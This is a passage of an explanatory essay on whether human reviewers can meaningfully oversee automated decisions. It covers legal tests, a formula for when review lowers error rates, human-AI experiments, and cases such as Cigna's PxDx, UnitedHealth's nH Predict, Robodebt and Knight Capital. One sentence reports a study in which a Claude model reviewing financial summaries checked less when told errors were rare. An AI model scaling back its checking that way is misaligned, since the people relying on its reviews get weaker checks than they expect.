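California's privacy agency has adopted regulations that also protect employees, and companies must comply with the part on automated decisions from January 2027. A person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret the output, analyze it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Suppose the clerk worked in a delivery company's personnel department and accepted 99% of the software's recommendations to dismiss drivers. She would still pass the test if she understood the recommendations, also read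 the drivers' explanations, and could keep a driver on. If she read only the recommendations, the regulations would treat the dismissals as automated. The company would then have to tell workers about the system and, in many cases, let them opt out or appeal to a person.

### Green's objection

All these tests assume that a capable person with enough authority can oversee an algorithm effectively. Ben Green doubts this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies on how governments should use algorithms. Some restricted decisions made without any human, some required that officials keep the discretion to overrule the software, and others required that human involvement be meaningful. Green argues, based on experiments with reviewers, that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight such policies require.

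Green also argues that the policies do harm. Suppose a welfare office wants software that often wrongly flags people for fraud. When critics object, the office replies that an official will make every final decision. The legislature accepts this, and the office buys the software. The official fails to catch the errors, and when the harm becomes public, the office can blame her. Green, quoted by Wilson and colleagues, calls this "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability.

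This charge depends on the first one, because if officials did catch the errors, their oversight would be a good reason to approve the software. It also depends on what would have happened without the promise of oversight. If the legislature would have refused the software, the promise did harm. If the office would have bought it anyway and run it with nobody checking, even a poor reviewer may have spared a few people from its errors. Green's argument is strongest for controversial systems such as fraud detection, where officials need an answer to their critics, and weaker for routine software that nobody would have opposed.

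Green proposes replacing human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could use the algorithm only if they approved.

For the clerk, this would mean a trial before the launch. Suppose the bank runs 1,000 old loan files through the software, knows from the repayment records that the software gets 50 wrong, and asks her to review all 1,000 decisions. If she still accepts 990, she has missed at least 40 errors, and the bank can't present her as a safeguard. If the software gets only 10 wrong and she overrides those 10, she has also accepted 99% of the decisions but made no mistakes. None of the legal tests above requires anyone to check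 how many errors the reviewer catches, although the draft standard's tests for automation bias would be a step towards it.

Green wrote about governments, but a private bank has no legislature to approve its software. A regulator would have to do it, and few regulators could examine every scoring model in use. Democratic approval can also go wrong. Elected ministers adopted Australia's Robodebt scheme, and a majority may be content with a system that is harsh on a minority. The people it treats harshly would still need someone who could look at their own case.

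Besides catching the software's mistakes, reviewers can consider facts that weren't available to it. The baker, for example, can tell the clerk about the roadworks. Article 22 gives people the right to present their side for this reason, and a vote on the system before its launch can't replace that right. But the right only helps if the clerk has time to listen and is allowed to act on what she hears.

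Gaube and colleagues accept much of Green's diagnosis, including that people may sometimes be unable to provide effective oversight, but they would improve oversight rather than abandon it. They judge it by whether it makes harm rarer and less severe, and they distinguish three aims. The least ambitious is for a person to take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. The second is for the person to detect individual errors, and the most ambitious is for the person and system together to do better than either alone. They also divide oversight among several people. Besides the clerk, a developer might watch for declining accuracy, and a compliance officer might have the power to order the bank to retrain the model. Oversight could then work even if the clerk missed most errors, as long as the bank didn't rely on her to catch them.

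That is a good answer to the claim that oversight can't work, but a weaker defense of laws that mainly require a competent person with an override button. The two proposals are also closer than they look, because Green would allow a human reviewer if the agency had shown that the reviewer helps, and Gaube and colleagues also want evidence of effectiveness. The remaining question is who has to prove it, and when. The Amsterdam judges made Uber prove that its reviewers mattered, but only after the drivers had lost their work and gone to court. Green would have required that proof before any driver lost access to the app.

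## Whether a reviewer can tell a wrong decision from a right one

Anyone who has to prove that a reviewer helps, as Uber had to in court, needs to know how many of the software's mistakes she corrects and how many of its correct decisions she changes to wrong ones. The second number is easy to overlook. The bank's $4 review looked worthwhile partly because the example assumed that number was zero.

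### When review lowers the error rate

Write *e* for the share of the software's decisions that are wrong. A reviewer catches a share *d* of those errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct decisions. The final error rate is

*e*(1 − *d*) + *f*(1 − *e*)

The first term covers the errors she misses, and the second covers the errors she adds. Suppose the bank's software gets 2% of 10,000 loan applications wrong, and the clerk catches half of those errors but overturns 3% of the correct decisions. She corrects 100 of the 200 errors but wrongly overturns 294 of the 9,800 correct decisions. The bank ends up with 394 errors, and the error rate rises from 2% to 3.94%.

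Review lowers the error rate only if *ed* > *f*(1 − *e*), which is the same as

*d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

| Software's error rate (*e*) | *d*/*f* must exceed | If she catches half the errors, *f* must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 2% | 49 | 1.0% |
| 0.5% | 199 | 0.25% |

In the first inequality, *ed* is the rate at which the clerk correctly overrides the software, and *f*(1 − *e*) is the rate at which she mistakenly overrides it. So for yes-or-no decisions, her review lowers the error rate exactly when more than half of her overrides are right. If she overrides the software ten times in 1,000 applications, an auditor can find out whether she helps by examining those ten files.

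The formula counts every error equally, which is often a mistake. If the errors she catches are *K* times as bad as the errors she adds, review is worthwhile when *K* × *ed* > *f*(1 − *e*). In the example, *K* has to exceed 2.94. A welfare office that uses software to stop suspicious payments might easily meet that condition, because wrongly cutting off a family's rent money is probably much more than three times as bad as wrongly paying a claim for another month.

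The formula also assumes that overturning a wrong decision makes it right, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one. Measuring *d* and *f* also requires knowing which decisions were wrong. A bank never learns whether a borrower it refused would have repaid, so it can measure them only on cases with a known answer, such as errors it plants itself.

### Where the reviewer draws the line

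A manager who wants the clerk to catch more errors may tell her to be more suspicious. She will then reject more wrong decisions, but also more right ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people pick out a signal from noise, to separate two things that affect a reviewer's results. Sensitivity is how well she can tell flawed work from sound work. The criterion is how much evidence of a flaw she needs before she rejects something. Being more suspicious changes her criterion but doesn't improve her sensitivity. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that accuracy alone can hide such a change, since people may be equally accurate under two ways of presenting AI advice while requiring different amounts of evidence.

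In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured how well experts can tell an AI's wrong judgments from its right ones. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos on ten criteria, then rated their agreement with the scores and reasons given by an AI system built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 26 usable planted errors. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with it. If one planted error and one correct score were picked at random, the experts' ratings would show more agreement with the correct score 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

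That result is respectable, but it would be useless in some settings. The next table shows what happens as a reviewer with this ability moves her threshold for calling a decision wrong, on the standard assumption that her impressions of good and bad decisions follow bell curves.

| Correct decisions she overturns (*f*) | Errors she catches (*d*) | Final error rate if the software errs 20% of the time | Final error rate if it errs 2% of the time |
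|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (approves everything) | 0% | 20.0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 10% | 18.8% | 2.8% |
| 3% | 20% | 18.4% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 41% | 19.9% | 11.0% |

With the weaker software, the reviewer reduces errors if she overturns less than about 10% of the correct decisions, and adds errors if she overturns more. With the better software, her review leaves more errors than the software made alone in every row except the first, so she does best by approving practically everything. It would then be hard to tell a conscientious reviewer who understood her own limits from one who approved decisions without reading the files.

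### People paired with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared a person alone, an AI system alone, and the person using the AI. In nearly all of them, the person made the final decision. The paper measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much results vary. On average, people using AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. People using AI did 0.46 better than people alone where people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

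Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that used the same interface and the same AI accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they added more errors to the AI's answers than they removed. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

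Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a later, continuing review of experiments with generative AI, in which AI agents find the studies and extract the results. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers and showed the same pattern. Human-AI pairs did 0.53 better than people alone and 0.35 worse than the better of the two working alone, though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. The review includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so it lags behind the newest models. People have checked only small samples of the agents' work.

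The dermatology experiment in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate *d* and *f*. In it, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw an answer with citations from an assistant running on Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

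In this study, we can treat the AI's answer as the decision and the physician as its reviewer. By the study's counts, the AI was wrong in 92 of 736 cases, or 12.5%. The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those 92, so *d* was 34%. They ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases the AI got right, so *f* was about 10%. Their final error rate was 17.4%, so they would have done better by copying every AI answer. For review to break even at the AI's error rate, *d* had to be seven times *f*, but it was only about three times *f*.

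This doesn't mean that dermatologists should copy the AI. The questions came from existing question banks, which may have been in the model's training data. When Llama 4 answered open-ended questions about recently published cases, it was right only 62% of the time, even with retrieved sources. Physicians can also examine a patient, which the multiple-choice questions didn't allow.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues ran a larger trial with a stronger model in *First, do NOHARM* (2025, since updated). They had 101 American physicians write treatment plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but they still scored below those of leading AI systems working alone. These physicians trusted the AI too little. They often left out its good recommendations, and those who used it exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it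 on average. Adding everything it recommended to their own plans would have produced better plans than either the physicians' or the AI's, so the physicians evidently knew things that the AI had missed.

Some evidence suggests that automation bias is weaker at work than in the laboratory. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies of AI that explains its advice and none in four others. Five of the nine had hired online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did something close to their real job, the bias was much weaker or absent. The bank's clerk may therefore be more careful than an online worker paid by the task. Even so, physicians in a study by Biro and colleagues caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted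 in AI-drafted messages to patients, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

### A warning about discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a different kind of fault, discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking in Germany and Italy. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition or decided how much borrowed money to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

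A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both, favoring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers showed this last group the AI's preferences and told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI, which discriminated, just as often as the fair one. Without AI advice, they had favored women over men. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI reversed it and also shifted choices against Italians. The advice had these effects even though the professionals ignored much of it. When the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which Gaudeul and colleagues describe as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias.

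The warning shows that detection was only part of the problem. Following either AI would have earned most participants more money, and discriminating cost them nothing. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A reviewer can't be expected to catch errors if her employer hasn't told her what counts as an error. A bank that wants the clerk to stop discrimination has to tell her so and accept that some of her overrides will look like mistakes in its profit figures.

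The payments in this experiment were only a few euros and no one lost a real job, so the size of the effect in real workplaces is uncertain. A University of Washington experiment, described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, had a similar result. People chose three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, but people's choices followed the AI's bias.

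### Why better software is harder to check

When software's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the reviewer must become more than five times as good at telling errors from correct decisions just to avoid doing harm. But she is likely to catch a smaller share of errors as they become rarer.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of them. As the cancerous share rose, misses fell and false alarms rose. Radiologists and airport baggage screeners show the same effect. A clerk searching for two bad decisions in a hundred has a similar job, although the students were looking for diseased cells rather than an AI's mistakes.

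Part of the effect is sensible. If nearly every decision is right, a slight doubt about one of them is probably mistaken, so the reviewer should want more evidence before rejecting that decision. AI reviewers seem to make the same adjustment. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewing financial summaries could look up the original figures, and it checked less when told in its instructions that errors were rare. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that trust can also exceed what the evidence warrants, because each satisfactory use increases it and severe failures are too rare to correct it. They have not measured this.

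A reviewer may also know less than the system. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave laypeople questions too hard for most of them, along with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. In one study, participants researched the AI's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. The researchers also reanalyzed an earlier, more hopeful experiment, in which people with an AI had done better than either alone. They concluded that the people had probably helped by knowing facts the model lacked, but this advantage shrinks as models learn more.

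The errors that remain may be harder to see as well. In the trial by Wu and colleagues, omissions made up more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors. A doctor can notice a wrong dose on the page, but she will notice a missing test only if she thinks of it herself. Long tasks cause a similar problem. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) that people checking a detailed log of an AI agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences.

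Still, someone with much less general knowledge than the system may know the one fact that matters. Even if the baristas in Stockholm knew less about running a business than the AI agent Mona, they could object to its order of 120 eggs because they knew the café had no stove.

### What the remedies achieve

Explanations are the most popular remedy, with mixed results. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review found that they did not significantly affect the performance of human-AI pairs. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI that provided explanations, though those studies may have differed in other ways. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

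The dermatology experiment suggests that explanations can backfire by making a wrong answer convincing. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the AI's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Trusting the citations was reasonable on average, because the AI was right 93% of the time when physicians judged that a citation supported its answer and 66% of the time otherwise. The 48 cases are a small sample, and the experiment did not assign good and bad citations at random.

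*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports earlier research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. The clerk can check "income fell by 40% in March" against the baker's accounts in a few seconds, but she can do little with "this file resembles past defaults". A clearer display may not be enough. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built one that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

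Another remedy is to make the reviewer decide before she sees the AI's answer. According to *Trusting the Tool*, this also reduces over-reliance, but it doesn't eliminate it. The physicians in the dermatology experiment all answered first, and they still gave up 17 of their 48 correct answers when the AI disagreed and was wrong. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so we can't tell how many more they would have given up without this remedy. Deciding first also removes most of the time saved by using the software. And the reviewer should not show the AI her first opinion, because *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that a model can repeat a clinician's view as though it were an independent conclusion.

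A related method is to show the reviewer arguments for both answers. When Recchia and colleagues tried this with 192 people, it improved accuracy when the AI was wrong but gave no overall advantage. Under the formula, it would suit decisions where missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm.

Planted test errors have a clearer effect. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete at labeling medical images. One in five of the real images showed a cancerous cell. People also labeled test images mixed in with the real ones, and learned after each test image whether they had been right. When half the test images were cancerous instead of a fifth, people missed fewer of the real cases but raised more false alarms. The change had mainly made them more willing to call an image cancerous. A bank that plants many errors in the clerk's files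 should therefore expect both *d* and *f* to rise, which may be what it wants if missed errors are expensive. Planted errors also let the bank measure *d*, which it could otherwise only guess.

A majority vote of several human reviewers can miss more errors than a single reviewer. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, a majority vote of seven students missed more cancerous cells than a single student did on average, because each student was more likely than not to miss a given cancerous cell. If three reviewers each catch 40% of errors independently, a majority vote catches only 35%.

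A second AI system has more promise, if it makes different mistakes. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, the worst 30, and all of them together 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, so *f* is unknown, and an author who acted on every complaint might have made the papers worse. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies gave safer medical advice than a model reviewing its own work, but the gain depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer.

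A second system can also make the human reviewer more useful. Suppose the bank runs another program that is also wrong on 2% of applications, and the two make their mistakes independently. Out of 10,000 applications, they will disagree on 392 and both be wrong on only 4. The clerk reads only the 392. Exactly one program is right on each, so the first program's error rate on the files she reads is 50% instead of 2%, and she helps if she does any better than guessing. If she picks the right program 77% of the time, which matches how well the experts in the video study could tell a planted error from a correct score, the total falls from 200 errors to about 94, whereas the same ability made matters worse when she reviewed every file.

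The two programs' mistakes probably won't be independent. If the programs share half their mistakes, 100 errors never reach the clerk and about 146 remain in total. She may also be right less than 77% of the time, since files on which two good programs disagree are likely to be hard.

Information that both programs lack is a bigger problem for the baker. Neither has any record that the roadworks outside her shop will end in June, so both refuse her, and the clerk never sees the file. The bank would need another way to get such cases to the clerk, such as letting refused applicants ask for a review or sending the clerk a random sample of the files on which the programs agree.

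## The time, authority and incentive to refuse

A reviewer who is good at spotting bad decisions still needs time to read the files. An eight-hour day has 28,800 seconds, so if she must approve 1,000 decisions a day, she has 28.8 seconds for each, without breaks. If reading a file properly takes six minutes, she can read only 80 and has no time for the other 920. If the software gets 20 of the 1,000 wrong and she catches half the errors in the files she reads, she will catch about one mistake a day. In a test that gave her time to read every file, she would have caught ten.

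Besides time, she needs her refusal to take effect and her employer not to punish her for it. Real cases seldom lack only one of these conditions, but some come close.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system called PxDx at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. A program checks each test or treatment against a list of the conditions for which Cigna accepts it, and flags the claims that don't match. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so Cigna's doctors signed the denials. Former employees said the doctors did this in batches, without opening patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

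At an average of 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At six minutes each, they would have taken 30,000 hours, or about 94 doctors working full-time for those two months. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which is one week's work at the average speed. These reviewers were qualified and could formally have approved any claim, but nobody can weigh a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, even if the system displays it.

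The lack of time was part of the design. Former executives told ProPublica that the ordinary way of rejecting a claim, with a review by a nurse and then a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without question. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It estimated that this would lead it to reject 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. The saving depended on the doctors not looking at the claims, since a $200 review of each denial would have turned it into a loss. Cigna also sent the doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

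Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody goes without care because the review happens after treatment. The patient may still have to pay the bill. Most of the denials may also have been correct, since Cigna's list may be medically sound, and a hasty signature on a correct denial does no harm. ProPublica's figures show how little the doctors checked, but not how often the program was wrong.

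One denial was certainly wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An outside reviewer ruled for him seven months after the test. The second doctor did consult the records, so more time would not have prevented every wrong denial. Few patients are as persistent, and Cigna expected only 5% to appeal.

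Members of Cigna's health plans have sued the company in California, alleging that it denied them the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require, The Hospitalist reports. Cigna was still contesting the case in September 2026, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026).

### Who may say yes, and who may say no

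A lawsuit against another insurer, UnitedHealth, is about whether trained staff could disagree with a program without risking their jobs. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of the US government's health insurance for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital by comparing them with about six million others in a database. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022, aged 91. According to Potter, the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

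The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company set its staff a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, a nurse could give one patient extra days only by taking days from others. Her training and her knowledge of the patient would count for little, because acting on them would put her job at risk.

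UnitedHealth denies that the program decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a division of labor between about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and therapists, and about 122 doctors. A coordinator may approve care but not deny it. If she can't tell whether the plan covers a patient's stay, she refers the case to a doctor, who reviews it individually and, the company says, without relying on nH Predict.

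If that is how it works, it is a good design, because the person who deals with the patient can approve care alone but only a doctor can deny it. But the company says coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care. They have the final say on the date, but if the program suggests day 14 instead of day 20 and they follow it, they consider ending coverage six days sooner. A coordinator under pressure to shorten stays could also refer doubtful cases to a doctor that she would otherwise have approved. That pressure would then lead to more denials even if every doctor decided honestly.

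No court has decided which account is true. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs proceed with the claim that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of March 9 requires the company to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors. Those documents should show more about how free the reviewers were than any description of the procedure. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth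 also brought its own staff and procedures, so the increase can't be attributed to the software.

In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defense more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). The plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) schedules the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

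The complaint's often-repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate is based on the plaintiffs' belief that patients who challenge a denial win more than 90% of the time. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this does not mean that 90% of all denials are wrong. The complaint's other widely quoted figure, that only 0.2% of patients appeal, comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which are a different kind of insurance.

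Potter gives better figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole. In 2023 insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval, patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. If exactly 80% succeeded and every appeal was decided correctly, then 9.6% of all denials (0.12 × 0.8) were wrongly made and overturned, and 2.4% were rightly made and upheld. Patients didn't appeal the other 88%, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9.6% to 97.6%. Narrowing that range would require re-examining a random sample of the denials that weren't appealed.

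### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015 and moved online in 2016, took officials out of most of the process of checking whether people on benefits had been overpaid. Government computers had long compared the earnings these people reported with what their employers reported to the tax office. The computers found far more mismatches than staff could examine, so officials looked into about 20,000 a year and could ask an employer for payslips before claiming that anyone owed money. Under Robodebt, the government sent about 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to explain the mismatch themselves. If they didn't reply, or could no longer find old payslips, the system spread their yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

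Suppose a student earned A$1,200 a fortnight for half the year, A$15,600 in all, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the other half. Averaged over the year, her income was A$600 a fortnight. The system would count A$600 of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights when she truthfully reported earning nothing. An official with her payslips would have seen the mistake quickly.

In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated in this way was unlawful. A judge later put the total claimed at about A$1.76 billion, from some 433,000 people. The Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

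Many people had noticed the error. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the Commission she had warned senior colleagues that the debts were wrong, without effect. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled repeatedly that an average could not prove a debt. An appeal against his rulings would have led to a published decision, but the department did not appeal, so each ruling helped only one person and the letters kept going out. Taylor and Carney had the competence to recognize the error and the courage to say so, but neither had the authority to stop the scheme.

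A human in the loop would have fixed only part of Robodebt. Officials had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging was unlawful, and the government went ahead because it wanted the savings. A clerk under orders to accept averages would have raised the same false debts, but far more slowly. The new system sent as many letters in a week as staff had handled cases in a year. Before automation, the staff's limited working hours had accidentally limited the damage.

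### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Staff at Knight Capital, a US stock-trading firm, had every reason and every right to intervene when its software malfunctioned on August 1, 2012, but the firm still lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, found that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of Knight's eight servers. An old program on that server did not register when an order was complete, so it kept trading and turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Staff saw the positions growing but could not find the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the other seven servers, which spread the fault to those too.

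Speed was part of the problem, but so was the lack of a clear warning. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault. Nobody had designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. A clear warning at 8 a.m. would have given someone an hour and a half to act.

Once trading began, only an automatic limit could have kept the loss small. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The positions reached about $6.65 billion, growing by an average of $2.5 million a second, so a working limit could have halted the program almost at once. People would still have been in control, because they would have chosen the limit beforehand, with time to think.

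Exchanges use a similar device for the market as a whole. If the S&P 500 index of large US companies falls 7% below the previous day's close, US exchanges normally halt all share trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and each halt gave traders time to read the news. A market-wide halt would not have helped Knight, because the market came nowhere near a 7% fall that day. Halts can also cause the rush they are meant to stop. China introduced them in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and a halt for the rest of the day after 7%. Both took effect twice in the first week, and the second time the market was open for less than half an hour. Many observers thought investors were selling early for fear of being locked in, and regulators dropped the rule within days.

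A bank whose lending software normally refuses 20% of applicants could set such a limit by having the software stop whenever refusals pass 40% in an hour, until a person finds out why. This works for sudden, unusual faults. It would not have stopped Robodebt, because the government wanted to send 20,000 letters a week.

### When thinner review does no visible harm

All these cases involve failures, because journalists and courts investigate failures. A company where reviewers have less time and nothing goes wrong rarely makes the news. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that might be an example. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The firm measured output by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues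 normally review before accepting. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

Output per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month. The number of reviewers grew much less than the number of changes, and each change received less review.

| | Before or early in the rollout | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
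| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The load per reviewer doubled, but the typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, and nearly all the extra work was approving changes without comment. The share of changes that reverted an earlier one did not rise. Within two weeks of an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. Neither measure shows the drop in quality that would be expected if review needs time.

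This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is how He and colleagues read it. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or many of the old human reviews may never have caught much. Either way, a company should not protect reviewing time for its own sake.

Revert rates miss many problems, however. Somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can undo the change that caused it, and fewer people were now reading the code. Programmers also often repair a faulty change with another change instead of reverting it. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level at April 2026 usage levels, compared with 1.8 times for all changes, but He et al. could not tell whether the fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. A security hole, or code that nobody can understand a year later, may never lead to a revert. Even if the failure rate stays at 1%, doubling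 the number of changes from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the number of failures from 10 to 20.

The result is also hard to apply to insurance or welfare. A firm usually suffers when its own change breaks a program, and it can undo the change. But when an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for nursing care, the patient suffers and the insurer's figures look better. The closest equivalent to a revert is a successful appeal, and most patients don't appeal.

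### Why an override rate proves little

If a company's own quality figures can mislead, a regulator might ask it to publish how often its reviewers override the software. A rate of zero over thousands of difficult cases would be suspicious. But a low rate, like the bank clerk's, can mean either good software or careless review, and a high rate is no easier to interpret. Four invented reviewers, each handling 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, illustrate the problem.

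| Reviewer | Errors by the software | Overrides | Correct overrides | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with good software | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Hurried, with poor software | 100 | 5 | 4 | 97 |
| Careful, with poor software | 100 | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Nervous, with good software | 5 | 100 | 4 | 97 |

The careful reviewer with good software and the hurried one with poor software both override 0.5% of decisions, but the first leaves 2 errors and the second leaves 97. When reviewers override 10% of decisions, the careful one corrects most of the errors made by poor software, while the nervous one adds many errors to decisions that were nearly all correct.

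The override rate also doesn't show the direction of the overrides. Staff with a target for shorter stays might override the software often, but always to send patients home sooner. And once a regulator treats a 5% rate as acceptable, an insurer can reach it by overruling only the denials that cost it least to reverse.

Publication would be more useful if companies had to report overrides in each direction separately, along with the share that an independent auditor found correct in a random sample. The auditor should also sample decisions that the reviewer left alone. Otherwise the hurried reviewer would look excellent because four of her five overrides were good, even though she missed 96 errors. Kasneci and Kasneci would add the average time per case and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. They also want organizations to check afterwards whether reviewers could change outcomes.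 That last check would have exposed Robodebt, where people's objections changed nothing.

### Making a refusal possible

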